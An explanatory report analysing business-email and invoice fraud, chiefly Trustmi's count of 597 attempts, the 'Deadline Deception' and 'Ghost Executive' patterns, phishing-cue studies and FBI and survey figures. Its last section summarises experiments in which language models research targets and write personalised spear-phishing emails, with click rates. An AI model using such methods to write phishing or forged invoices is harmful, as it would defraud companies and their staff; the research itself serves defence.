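In Deadline Deception, the attacker sends forged paperwork with a false deadline, such as an overdue notice, a final demand or a requirement to pay by the end of the day, to get the money released before the checks are finished. According to SecurityInfoWatch, about 97 of the 597 attempts Trustmi counted in the first half of 2026 (16%) were of this kind. Trustmi said the pattern was almost absent from its data a year earlier and had grown faster than any other it tracked.

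### A deadline that suits the job

Many phishing emails pressure the reader to act quickly, for example by warning that an account will close unless the reader clicks a link within 24 hours. Most people have no reason to expect such a warning, and nothing outside the message supports it.

An accounts payable clerk expects some invoices to be late because they get stuck waiting for approval or go to the wrong mailbox. Tarrowby's overdue notice can show an invoice number, an original due date and the number of days late, just as a real reminder would. It also makes the clerk's employer, the food manufacturer, seem to have missed a payment, and asking more questions would only delay it further. This may partly explain why only 22% of the employees Trustmi (2026) polled named unusual urgency as a warning sign.

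Documents can also make a false deadline easier to disprove. If Tarrowby's bill is 40 days overdue, someone at the manufacturer should have received it well over a month ago, and the clerk can look for it in the accounting system and the shared mailbox. A missing invoice doesn't prove fraud, since real ones get lost, but it gives the clerk a reason to ask who ordered the work. A demand for payment by the end of the day doesn't depend on any earlier document, so the clerk may have nothing to look for.

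### Cases at the boundary

A reminder about a real debt isn't Deadline Deception, even if it is sharply worded. Suppose the manufacturer forgets to pay for its six pumps, and Corriden sends a reminder ten days after the due date. The purchase order, the warehouse record and the original invoice all support Corriden's claim.

The case becomes harder if an intruder in Corriden's mailbox finds the reminder and resends it with a different account number. The manufacturer does owe the money and is late, so only the bank details are false. Strictly, this is vendor impersonation, because the deadline is real. The distinction matters because the two frauds call for different checks. Searching the company's records can expose an invented debt, but here it would turn up a real invoice and reassure the clerk, who needs to confirm the bank account instead.

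A real vendor can also invent a deadline. Corriden, short of cash, might threaten to stop deliveries unless the manufacturer pays by five o'clock, even though the agreed terms allow another week. The invoice would still be genuine, and the money would go to the right company. If the manufacturer treated pressure as proof of fraud, it would keep flagging suppliers like Corriden, and its staff might start to ignore the warnings.

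Now suppose Tarrowby sends its forged invoice with ordinary 30-day terms. This isn't Deadline Deception, because the definition works only if the deadline is so short that the employee would have to skip or postpone a normal check to meet it. The 30-day deadline is also false, since the manufacturer owes Tarrowby nothing, but if any false deadline counted, so would almost every fake invoice. The longer deadline doesn't make the invoice safer to pay, because nothing about the invoice would prompt the clerk to call the plant manager, even with a month to do so.

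The $95,000 invoice at BlitzMetrics also counts as Deadline Deception by the same test. It offered half price for payment the next morning, whereas Trustmi's examples all involve demands. A clerk who wanted the discount would still have had less than a day to check the invoice.

### Experiments on urgency and authority

Most research on false deadlines comes from studies of phishing, which usually measure clicks rather than payments. Researchers use the term "cues" for the features of a message that push the reader to act. A deadline is an urgency cue, and a message from a senior manager contains an authority cue.

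In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) rated nine simulated phishing emails for authority and urgency cues. An organization had sent the emails to 62,000 employees over six weeks. Employees were more likely to click when an email contained authority cues. With only nine emails, though, one unusually convincing message could have had a large effect on the result.

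Later studies differ on whether urgency or authority is the stronger cue. *A real world study on employees' susceptibility to phishing attacks* (De Bona and Paci, 2020) tested 191 employees of an Italian company and found them more vulnerable to urgency than to authority. *Quantifying Persuasion* (Lawall, 2025) examined 300 phishing samples and found that scarcity, a category that normally includes limited-time offers, was the most common tactic. But scarcity did not significantly predict whether an attack succeeded, while authority did.

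Urgency also had the strongest effect of any email feature in *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025). Average susceptibility was 0.695 for emails with urgency cues and 0.529 for those without. The difference is considerable, but the study analyzed it with Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of scores rather than their averages.

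The experiment most relevant to accounts payable included invoice emails, which asked the reader to confirm or review a purchase order. In *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility*, Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan (2023) asked 271 UK adults to imagine working for a technology supplier and decide whether they would respond to each of 30 emails. The emails covered five subjects, and each version of a subject used a different persuasion technique. The table shows the share of participants who chose to respond.

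| Subject of the email | No technique | Urgency | Authority | Urgency and authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 83% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 85.6% |
| Personal pay or leave | 51.3% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Survey | 46.9% | 25.1% | 69% | 40.5% |
| Loss of account access | 36.9% | 41% | 43.2% | 48.7% |
| Conference | 24.4% | 38% | 69.7% | 46.1% |

Urgency raised the response to the invoice by only 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers used a very strict threshold because they ran 146 tests, but the same kind of test would not have found this difference significant at the usual 5% level either. Urgency raised the response by 26 points in the emails about pay or leave and lowered it by almost 22 in the survey emails. Most participants would have answered the invoice anyway, so a deadline could not have increased the response much.

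This result is evidence against the idea that a deadline makes a fake invoice much more persuasive. It is weaker evidence on whether a deadline stops people from checking, because the participants saw no sender's address, had unlimited time and could only choose whether to respond, which might have meant asking the sender a question. A deadline could still lead a clerk who would have processed the invoice anyway to skip a verification call.

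Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, came closer to testing that. They had 170 people in China judge whether 16 messages were genuine or deceptive. Half had a time limit for each message, set slightly above the other half's average time. The group with the limit was worse at telling fraud from genuine messages, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Time pressure explained about 4.5% of the variation in scores, a modest effect.

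The time limit made a significant difference for frauds that threatened a loss but not for those that offered a gain, perhaps because an offer that looks too good is already a strong clue. An overdue notice threatens a loss, so this finding fits Deadline Deception. The half-price offer at BlitzMetrics might have been easier to recognize as fraud. However, the time limit in the experiment was real, while a forged deadline has an effect only if the clerk believes it. A clerk with hundreds of invoices to process at the end of the month may face both real time pressure and a forged deadline.

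A false deadline may work because people concentrate on the urgent part of a message and overlook its source, grammar and spelling. The review *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation* describes this effect, but also cites evidence that the need for a quick decision did not change how people processed phishing emails.

Some of the disagreement may arise because readers react to urgency in opposite ways. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed each of 180 US workers about eight AI-generated phishing emails and asked what made the most and least convincing ones seem believable or suspicious. Participants mentioned urgency as convincing 43 times and as suspicious 39 times. One said a warning about delays after 48 hours "got me thinking", while another asked, "why the pressure?"

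Participants more often mentioned how well a message fit their work, 220 times as convincing and 109 times as suspicious. Some of the suspicious cases involved tasks they never did. Forged paperwork could make a deadline fit a clerk's work, since clerks handle overdue invoices every week. But the study didn't test forged paperwork combined with a deadline, and its participants knew that every email was simulated phishing.

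Evidence about actual payments is rare. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that urgency had the strongest association with payment of the cues it examined, but its sample was so small that it treats the effect sizes only as a sign of direction. A job seeker deciding alone may also behave differently from a clerk in a company with payment rules. Together, the studies make it plausible that a deadline leads some employees to check less carefully, but they don't show that it reliably makes a fake invoice more convincing.

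### Attempts that fit both names

One email can contain both the forged payment approval used in Ghost Executive and the false deadline used in Deadline Deception, as in the convenience store and BlitzMetrics cases.

The typical attack Trustmi describes also has both elements. SecurityInfoWatch lists three phrases that fraudsters use to create urgency: "past due", "need today" and "CEO approved". With the third, the fraudster claims that the decision has already been made, as in Ghost Executive, and doesn't mention time. If Trustmi's analysts treated that phrase as a sign of urgency, a forged invoice with "CEO approved" on it could count as Deadline Deception without any deadline. Trustmi hasn't said whether one attempt can carry both names, so adding the 255 and the 97 could count some attempts twice.

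The false deadline discourages the phone call that would expose the forged approval, and the approval makes the call seem unnecessary.

An attempt can also shift from one category to the other. Crimson Kingsnake, the group that posed as lawyers and debt collectors, sometimes added a forged approval only after an employee questioned the bill. If the first message demanded immediate payment, it would fit Deadline Deception, while the forged approval would fit Ghost Executive. An analyst who recorded only the first message would classify the case differently from one who read the whole exchange.

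There is little evidence that combining an approval with a deadline works much better than using either alone. In the experiment by Raywood-Burke and colleagues, the invoice with both cues got a slightly lower response than the one with urgency alone. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study of phishing tests at a company, however, found that certain combinations of cues increased success, by about 15% in relative terms for the best one, while each cue alone correlated only weakly with success. But its example combination was an appeal to altruism in a personalized email that seemed to come from inside the company, which is quite different from an approval with a deadline.

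The effects of urgency and authority are difficult to separate in real data. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how 19,341 university employees responded to 17 simulated phishing campaigns from 2016 to 2020. Clicking on one email made an employee more likely to click on the next. This effect was stronger when the first email contained urgency cues and slightly weaker when it contained authority cues. But nearly all the urgent emails also contained authority cues, so the separate estimates depend heavily on a few emails. They also cover only repeat clicking, so they don't show whether urgency makes a first click more likely.

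### An old tactic with a count near zero

Fraudsters used time pressure long before 2026, as the FBI's 2016 notice shows. *A Temporal Analysis of Persuasion Principles in Phishing Emails* (Zielinska, Welk and colleagues, 2016) examined 887 phishing emails from three US universities and found that scarcity had become more common over the years.

Forged paperwork with a false deadline isn't new either. The 2021 campaign that Abnormal described used forged overdue invoices, and the 2025 campaign that Mimecast detected included urgent instructions to pay. So the technique was already in use when Trustmi saw almost none of it.

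A pattern can still be new to one company's customers, and Trustmi's statement concerned only its own data. The change is also too large to explain by chance. If false deadlines had also made up 16% of attempts in early 2025, Trustmi should have found around 19 among its 119. Finding only one or two would be extremely unlikely if the attempts were independent. Either more of these attempts reached Trustmi's customers in 2026, or Trustmi began counting them separately after previously putting them in another category.

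A change in classification alone could make Deadline Deception appear to grow faster than attempts overall. Suppose there were 19 such attempts in early 2025, but analysts filed most of them as fake invoices because Trustmi had no category for deadlines. The new category would then seem to jump from almost nothing to 97. Under the same rules for both years, it would have grown from 19 to 97, roughly fivefold. That is about as fast as the growth in all attempts, from 119 to 597, which relabeling would not affect.

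Even if Trustmi's definitions did not change, a growth rate that starts near zero depends on how the company classified a few attempts. If it found one attempt in early 2025, the count grew 97-fold, but if it found three, the count grew about 32-fold. Trustmi has not published the earlier count or said when it created the category. It could resolve much of the doubt by reclassifying the 119 attempts from 2025 under the 2026 definitions and publishing the result.

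## What the count of 597 attempts shows about the growth of fraud

Relabeling can't explain the rise in Trustmi's total, which went from 119 attempts in the first half of 2025 to 597 in the first half of 2026, 5.0 times as many. The count depends on three quantities:

attempts counted = payments monitored × attempts per payment × share of attempts recognized

A finance director who wants to know whether the danger has grown needs the number of attempts per payment. That rate rose fivefold only if Trustmi monitored as many payments in both periods, recognized the same share of attempts and kept the same rules about what to count. The result would apply to companies in general only if Trustmi's customers also resembled them.

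### How many payments Trustmi monitored

The largest gap in the evidence is that Trustmi hasn't published how many payments it screened or how many customers it had in either half-year. The March 2026 release carried in Financial IT gives a volume of over $240 billion a year. Nacha's partner listing gives the same amount for 2025, and Insight Partners repeated it in June 2026 as the current figure. Because the same figure is used for both years, it can't show growth between them, and no annual figure for an earlier year has been found.

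In an October 2025 release, Trustmi (2025) claimed to have protected over $300 billion of spending, apparently a running total since the company began. If customers paid 2025's $240 billion at an even pace, they had paid about $185 billion of it by then. That leaves about $115 billion for all earlier years combined, so the volume in 2025 would have been at least double that of 2024. This estimate is uncertain because both totals are rounded and, if volume was rising during 2025, more of the $300 billion belongs to earlier years. Still, it suggests that Trustmi's coverage was growing fast just before its count of attempts jumped.

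Other evidence suggests the same. According to the March release, Trustmi's staff grew by 51% in a year, and the company invested significantly in sales and marketing. It opened a program for resellers and other partners in February 2026, and existing customers were using the software for more of their payment process. The total number of customers can't be estimated from those Trustmi names publicly, because the published lists are only selections. CTech's *Trustmi raises $17 million for end-to-end payments security platform*, from 2023, mentions Takeda, Colgate-Palmolive and CNA, while the October 2025 release mentions Chipotle, CNA, United Rentals and monday.com.

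A new customer may also bring in old attempts. Trustmi starts by assessing a new customer's past payments, according to a profile on Treasury Dragons, a website about corporate treasury. The March release puts typical first-week findings at $300,000 to $15 million in "risk exposure". SecurityInfoWatch described the 597 attempts as "observed" in the first half of 2026, which could refer to when fraudsters made the attempts or when Trustmi found them. If Trustmi used the date of discovery, a run of new customers would raise the count without any new fraud.

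The October figures imply an average payment of about $10,000, so $240 billion a year would be roughly 12 million payments every six months. If Trustmi handled that many in early 2026, it found about one attempt in every 20,000 payments.

### How well Trustmi recognized attempts

Trustmi changed its software in the first half of 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Trustmi introduces enhanced Behavioral AI to target social engineering attacks* (2025) reports that the company announced new tools to detect unusual behavior and score its risk on February 26, 2025, when almost a third of the baseline period had passed. In March 2026, Trustmi announced a tool that looks for anomalies in purchasing and payment, another that checks new vendors, and a connection to Mimecast's email security product.

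Such tools can raise the count even if the number of attempts stays the same. For example, the count would rise by 50% if Trustmi recognized half of all attempts in early 2025 and three-quarters in early 2026. The actual shares are unknown, perhaps even to Trustmi, because a missed attempt leaves no record unless the customer later discovers a loss.

Reporting can greatly affect a count. In the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from APWG, an industry association that tracks phishing, the number of phishing email campaigns falls from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rises to 83,951 in the second. APWG notes that email systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it, which reduces the number of reports it receives. Phishing websites, which it counts separately, increased by only 10.1% between the first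 and second quarters of 2026, so the email count alone would have given a much higher figure for the growth of phishing.

Trustmi could largely settle the question of detection by running its 2026 software on stored data from early 2025. It should be able to do this, since it already examines new customers' past payments.

False alarms would also raise the count. SecurityInfoWatch's article calls the attempts "intent-driven", which presumably excludes honest mistakes such as duplicate invoices, but doesn't explain how Trustmi established intent. A real supplier that changes banks in a hurry can look much like a fraudster. If Trustmi wrongly counted a small fraction of such changes as fraud, false alarms would increase as it monitored more payments.

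### What Trustmi counted as one attempt

Suppose Tarrowby, the invented consultancy, sends its invoice to the clerk, the clerk's manager and the shared mailbox for invoices, and then sends each of them a reminder. An analyst could record one attempt for the invoice, three for the recipients or six for the emails. The choice of unit can change the count enormously, as with the August campaign that Microsoft described, which was one campaign but more than a million emails.

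Trustmi hasn't published its rule for counting attempts. Nothing suggests that the rule changed between the two periods, but at some point the company began sorting attempts into nine patterns. Analysts who start a systematic study may record attempts that they previously only blocked. The 119 attempts from early 2025 could then be those that survived in older records, while the 597 came from a deliberate search. Trustmi could resolve this by stating when and how it compiled the earlier figure.

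### Whether its customers are typical

Insight Partners describes Trustmi's customers as large enterprises in manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, hospitality and insurance. Fraudsters may well treat these companies differently from a school district or a builder with 12 employees. Companies may also buy fraud protection because someone has just tried to defraud them.

New customers can change the average even if no company faces more fraud than before. In an invented example, Trustmi has 100 customers in early 2025, each of which receives one attempt in six months. It then adds 100 larger companies that have always received three in six months. The count rises from 100 to 400 and the average per customer doubles, although each company receives as many attempts as before. Comparing only companies that were customers throughout both periods would avoid this problem and be more informative than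 the totals. Trustmi almost certainly has the data to do this.

### What remains of the fivefold rise

The increase in attempts per payment is 5.0 divided by both the growth in monitored payments and the improvement in detection. For example, if payments grew by a factor of 2.5 and detection improved by a factor of 1.5, attempts per payment would have risen by a factor of 1.3. The table shows the result for other combinations, using invented growth factors because Trustmi has published none.

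| Growth in monitored payments | Detection unchanged | Detection 1.5 times better | Detection twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 times | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2.5 times | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Ordinary growth for a young software company would explain much of the increase. There are signs that Trustmi was expanding and its software improving, so fraud probably grew by a factor of less than five, and possibly far less. But explaining the entire increase would take both strong growth in monitored payments and a large improvement in detection. If monitored payments grew by half and detection didn't improve, attempts per payment still more than tripled.

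Chance is a smaller problem. If the attempts were independent of one another, random variation would leave a 95% range of about 4.1 to 6.1 around the ratio of 5.0. (The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of 1/597 + 1/119, or 0.10, and most of that comes from the smaller count.)

Payment fraud attempts aren't independent, however, because one gang can send the same invoice to many companies. According to data from the email security company Fortra in APWG's report, transfer fraud by email rose steeply in the second quarter of 2026, and a single gang, Scripted Sparrow, was behind much of the increase. If Trustmi's attempts came in batches of ten, it effectively observed about 12 events in early 2025 and 60 in early 2026, and the range for the ratio widens to between 2.7 and 9.3. Chance still can't plausibly explain the whole rise. But a larger sample wouldn't correct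 for a larger customer base or better software, so the narrow range is little help in judging how far the ratio is from the truth.

### How much of the total the two names cover

Ghost Executive and Deadline Deception together accounted for about 255 to 352 of the 597 attempts (43% to 59%), depending on how many of the roughly 97 Deadline Deception attempts also contained a forged approval and so were among the roughly 255 Ghost Executive attempts. The remaining 245 to 342 attempts fit neither category.

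The true figure probably lies between these extremes, unless Trustmi's rules allow only one name per attempt. If false deadlines were equally common with and without a forged approval, about 41 attempts would have had both, and 52% of all attempts would fit at least one name. Whatever the overlap, at least four in ten attempts fit neither name, so a company that prepared only for the two named threats would ignore a large part of what Trustmi found.

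SecurityInfoWatch's article gives no figure for Ghost Executive in early 2025, but there were only 119 attempts of all kinds in that period, so Ghost Executive attempts at least doubled. If they made up 43% of the total then too, there were about 51, and they grew fivefold, as the total did. Trustmi's figures therefore don't show that forged approvals became a larger part of payment fraud.

Deadline Deception, which Trustmi called its fastest-growing pattern, accounts for about a fifth of the 478 additional attempts. Without those attempts, the 2026 count would be 500, still at least 4.2 times the earlier one.

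### Attempts without losses

The count includes an attempt whether or not anyone paid. Trustmi hasn't said how many of the 597 succeeded, how much money the fraudsters asked for, or how much the customers lost. A company's losses could have stayed the same while attempts rose fivefold. For example, if 5% of the attempts had succeeded in early 2025 and 1% in early 2026, fraudsters would have received about six payments in each period.

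Without dollar amounts for the attempts, the count is hard to reconcile with Trustmi's other claims. In APWG's report, Fortra puts the average wire transfer fraud request at $61,732 for the second quarter of 2026. At that average, all 597 attempts would be worth about $37 million. Yet in March Trustmi claimed to have prevented $1 billion in fraud to date, which would take about 16,000 attempts of that size. Even 2,000 attempts would have had to average $500,000 each to reach that total.

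The two claims may still be compatible. A fraudster who changes the bank details of a large enterprise's major supplier could divert millions in one payment. Trustmi may also count every later payment to a false account as prevented fraud. But without amounts, a reader can't tell whether the 597 attempts were mostly invoices for a few thousand dollars or included some that could have seriously hurt a company.

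### Complaints to the FBI

Other organizations' figures can differ from Trustmi's without contradicting them, because the figures cover different stages of a fraud. Suppose the food manufacturer's clerk phones the plant manager about Tarrowby's bill and doesn't pay it. If the manufacturer were a Trustmi customer, Trustmi would add one attempt to its count. In a survey, the manufacturer would say it had experienced business email compromise, whether it had received one such email or 50. APWG's count of phishing websites wouldn't change, because Tarrowby's email doesn't link to one. The FBI would record something only if someone at the company filed a complaint, which many people wouldn't bother to do for a fraud that failed. If the clerk had paid and the company had reported it, the FBI would have added $48,000 to its total of reported losses.

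The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints that businesses and individuals filed with its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The averages in the last column are losses divided by complaints.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

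BEC complaints rose by 16% in 2025 and losses by 10%. In 2024, complaints had been flat and losses had fallen, so losses grew by only 3% over the two years. Losses from all crimes reported to the center rose by 26% in 2025, so BEC's share of the total fell from about 17% to 15%.

In these figures, the fraud is expensive but steady from year to year. The figures end in December 2025, so they overlap only with the baseline period of Trustmi's comparison and wouldn't show a jump in early 2026. They therefore cast doubt only on the idea that such fraud had been growing fivefold each year before 2026.

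The FBI's BEC category is also much wider than invoice fraud. In March 2025, a senior citizen in Missouri who was about to close on a property received an email, supposedly from the title company, with instructions to wire over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The next month, a city government office in Oregon reported a BEC loss of over $6 million. The city had sent the money to the same account, which the FBI had already asked the bank to freeze, and the city's bank recalled the transfer. Only the second case could resemble fraud against accounts payable, but both count as BEC. A $6 million complaint equals about 49 average ones, so a few large cases can move the annual total.

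### Surveys of companies

Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) summarizes the Association for Financial Professionals' 2026 survey, in which 74% of organizations had experienced BEC in 2025, up from 63% in 2024. The headline refers to attempts, but these percentages are the share of organizations that had at least one.

The share of companies targeted is a poor measure of growth in attempts because it can't exceed 100%. If attempts fell on companies at random, a rise from 63% to 74% would correspond to about 35% more attempts per company, and a fivefold rise in attempts would have pushed the share above 99%. But attempts are uneven, since some companies are on many gangs' lists and others are on none. The increase could be considerably larger than 35%, because extra emails to a company that already receives them don't change the share. The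 rise in the share is better evidence that BEC reached more companies in 2025 than of how many more emails fraudsters sent.

Trustpair's *Fraud in the Cyber Era* (2026) reports another survey of companies. Trustpair sells software that checks who owns a bank account, so, like Trustmi, it benefits from concern about payment fraud. In the survey, 71% said that fraud attempts they believed used AI had increased over the past 12 months. This shows how widespread the impression of growth was but not how large the growth was, because a perceived rise from one attempt to two counts the same as a perceived rise from ten to 50.

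Trustpair also found that 62% of companies had experienced BEC, 58% invoice fraud and 29% executive impersonation. The BEC figure is 12 points below the other survey's, although both surveys cover roughly the same year. Differences in samples and wording can evidently produce a gap as large as the increase the Association for Financial Professionals found from 2024 to 2025. Trustpair's 29% is a share of companies, while Trustmi's 43% for Ghost Executive is a share of attempts, so the two figures don't conflict.

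### Fortra's exchanges with fraudsters

Fortra collects its data by corresponding with BEC fraudsters, in hundreds of exchanges a month, so it sees what they ask for, including requests that no company would have paid or reported. Many of the frauds in its data have nothing to do with invoices. In July 2026, fraudsters asked for gift cards in 50.2% of the attacks and for a wire transfer in only 12.0%. Another 25.6% were advance-fee frauds, in which the victim pays to receive a larger sum that never comes.

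Fraudsters ask for gift cards far more often than bank transfers, but 86% of the transactions reported in BEC complaints to the FBI were wire or ACH transfers. Trustmi monitors companies' payments to vendors, so it would probably never see a request that an assistant buy gift cards with a company card. The BEC attempts that Trustmi sees could therefore increase even if overall BEC volume falls.

Fortra's overall volume fell 12% from June to July. Wire transfer attacks fell 21%, and the average amount requested dropped from $71,295 to $44,100. Seven in ten requests were for between $10,000 and $50,000, a range that includes Tarrowby's bill and the invoices in Microsoft's August campaign. The decline doesn't contradict Trustmi's figures, which end in June and compare one year with the next.

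The second quarter of 2026 is more relevant because it falls within the period Trustmi studied. In APWG's report, Fortra found 88% more wire transfer attacks than in the first quarter. A fivefold rise over a year requires average growth of about 50% a quarter, so wire transfer attacks grew faster that quarter than Trustmi's totals would require. However, APWG's report and Fortra's monthly report both use Fortra's data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

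Scripted Sparrow's technique also matches Ghost Executive. According to Fortra, the gang sends fake invoices for executive coaching, with a forged exchange between the coaching firm and an executive at the target company. Fortra's findings are the strongest outside evidence that fraud of the Ghost Executive kind was increasing in the first half of 2026, and Fortra counts attacks differently from Trustmi. The findings also suggest a narrower explanation than a shift across all payment fraud. If one prolific gang caused much of the increase that Fortra saw, it may also have caused part of the increase in Trustmi's count, which could fall as quickly as it rose if the gang changed its methods or lost its bank accounts.

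## How much of this fraud is the work of AI

A single busy gang may explain part of the rise in Trustmi's count, and AI is another common explanation. Experiments give good evidence that AI can produce convincing forgeries. The evidence that criminals use it to produce the forgeries companies receive is weaker, and the claim that it caused the increase is close to a guess.

### What Trustmi says about AI

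SecurityInfoWatch lists "AI executive impersonation" among the common variants of Ghost Executive, but doesn't report how many attempts involved AI in either year. Gabay's remarks in the article don't mention AI, and the paper trail and approval history he described can be made with just a word processor.

Trustmi's analysts also graded the attempts for sophistication, rating nearly all of them medium to high and giving about two-thirds, or roughly 400, the highest grade. Trustmi noted that the grade reflects how convincingly the fraudsters constructed an attack, not how often they used generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request). For example, the fraudsters who altered real invoice emails from a transportation executive's mailbox might have earned a high grade without any AI.

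Trustmi hasn't published its criteria or any ratings for 2025, so the ratings don't show that attempts became more convincing either. Email filters probably removed many cruder attempts before they reached Trustmi's software, which would raise the average rating in any year.

### Traces of AI in an email or PDF

Rumbi Petrozzello, an accountant who sits on the board of a private investment firm, received an email, supposedly from the firm's chief executive, asking her to make a payment. Below the request was a long exchange between the chief executive and the chief financial officer, with accurate details about the firm. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* presents the email as a sign of how much generative AI has improved scams, but says it's impossible to know exactly how the scammer wrote it.

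It is normal to be uncertain whether AI wrote a fraudulent email. An email contains its text and a record of the servers it passed through, so a paragraph pasted from a chatbot can look the same as one the fraudster typed. Good grammar doesn't prove that AI was used, because many fraudsters write well and others reuse text.

A PDF often names the program that created the file, but this may be only the last program the fraudster used. If a chatbot wrote the line items on Tarrowby's invoice and a word processor saved them, the file would name the word processor. The fraudster can also change or delete the program's name. The recycled W-9 that Sublime Security examined contained traces of other scams, which showed that the form had been reused but did not show that AI was involved.

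Some AI tools mark the images they produce with a hidden watermark that other software can look for. Finding one is good evidence that AI made the image, but a missing watermark means little because many tools don't add one.

Writing style may also help show whether AI wrote a message. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) cites a style-based detection method that was 96% accurate. Accuracy in a test with known answers may not carry over to real invoices, which a fraudster can edit. Genuine suppliers also use chatbots to write emails, so even reliable detection of AI writing wouldn't show that an email was fraudulent.

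It is also unclear whether AI wrote the fabricated threads in the 2025 campaign that Mimecast detected. The title of Mendahun's article calls them AI-generated. The hidden labels in the emails' code would fit a chatbot's output, but a person could also have put them in a template.

### The FBI's first AI figures

In its 2025 figures, the FBI reported AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It counted 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). AI here is a label that analysts add to complaints of any crime type. PPC Land, a marketing news site, published the breakdown from the report's AI chapter, including $30,256,592 for BEC. The table compares these amounts with the FBI's totals for each crime type.

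| Crime type | Losses with the AI label | All losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | almost $13 million | $363 million | about 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1,315 million | 1.4% |
| BEC | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |

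The 1.0% figure for BEC is a poor estimate of the share of BEC that involves AI, because analysts added the label only when the complainant had mentioned AI. A clerk who pays an invoice after reading a well-written email has no reason to mention AI. Investment fraudsters use AI-generated videos of celebrities and executives, which a victim may later recognize as fake. The gap between 7.3% for investment fraud and 1.0% for BEC may reflect how visible AI is in each crime rather than how often criminals use it.

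The labeled share is the share of losses that involved AI, multiplied by the share of those losses for which the victim mentioned it. The FBI's figures are consistent with AI playing a part in half of BEC losses and victims mentioning it for 2% of those losses, or with AI playing a part in 5% and victims mentioning it for 20% of those.

According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI said its AI figures could be too low. PPC Land reports that the bureau argues the gap between investment losses labeled as AI-related and total investment losses proves many victims didn't know the scams used AI. The gap doesn't prove this, since it would be just as large if most investment scams used no AI. An undercount is still likely, because people often can't tell whether AI wrote a text.

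The label may also overcount AI, because it requires only a mention and a victim may blame AI for an email that a person wrote. iTnews therefore goes too far in describing the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" to involve AI.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share of losses stays at just over 4%. The federation appears to have adjusted for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without knowing that AI was involved.

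### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Experiments are a better test of ability because the researchers know who or what wrote each email. But most of them measure clicks on a link, and a fraudster with a fake invoice needs a payment.

In an early test, people still wrote more effective phishing emails than AI did. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), a study of 112 people, up to 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with up to 79% for emails that people had designed with psychological techniques.

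By the end of 2024, AI seemed to have caught up with human experts at writing phishing emails. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. For two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote a personal email. Click rates were 12% for ordinary phishing, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for the fully automated emails and 56% for AI emails with human help.

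Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between AI and the experts. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, an offer of a research collaboration, while the AI tool tailored each message. Individually tailored AI emails therefore did about as well as a good general email by experts, but the experiment didn't test how experts would have done with a separate email for each person.

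*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that included that comparison, and people did better than AI. As part of security training, 7,741 employees of a German university received phishing emails. For some employees, AI models used the person's email address to search for public information, then wrote a profile and an email. For 100 randomly chosen people, a senior researcher did the same work by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Everyone else received a generic email written by either AI or a person.

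Only about half the employees had any public information online, so only they could receive a personalized email. The last column of the table covers only these employees. Its rates for generic emails are rough because they are simple averages of three subgroups of about 100 people each.

| Type of email | Click rate, all recipients | Click rate, recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
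| Personalized by a person | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Personalized by AI | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Generic, by AI | 3.7% | about 6.8% |
| Generic, by a person | 4.1% | about 4.9% |

The study concludes that AI personalization almost triples the click rate, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by one of the institutes involved, puts the factor at 2.4. Both compare the 10.0% click rate for AI-personalized emails with the rate for generic emails that went mostly to people without public information, who clicked less often. Among people with public information, the click rate for AI-personalized emails was about 1.5 times the rate for the generic AI email and about twice the rate for the human-written one.

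The human lead over AI, 24.2% to 10.0%, has probably shrunk since. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own computer and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the rates.

More information didn't always make the AI emails more effective. Only 6.3% of the people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with over 12% of those with short or medium ones. Given longer profiles, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details.

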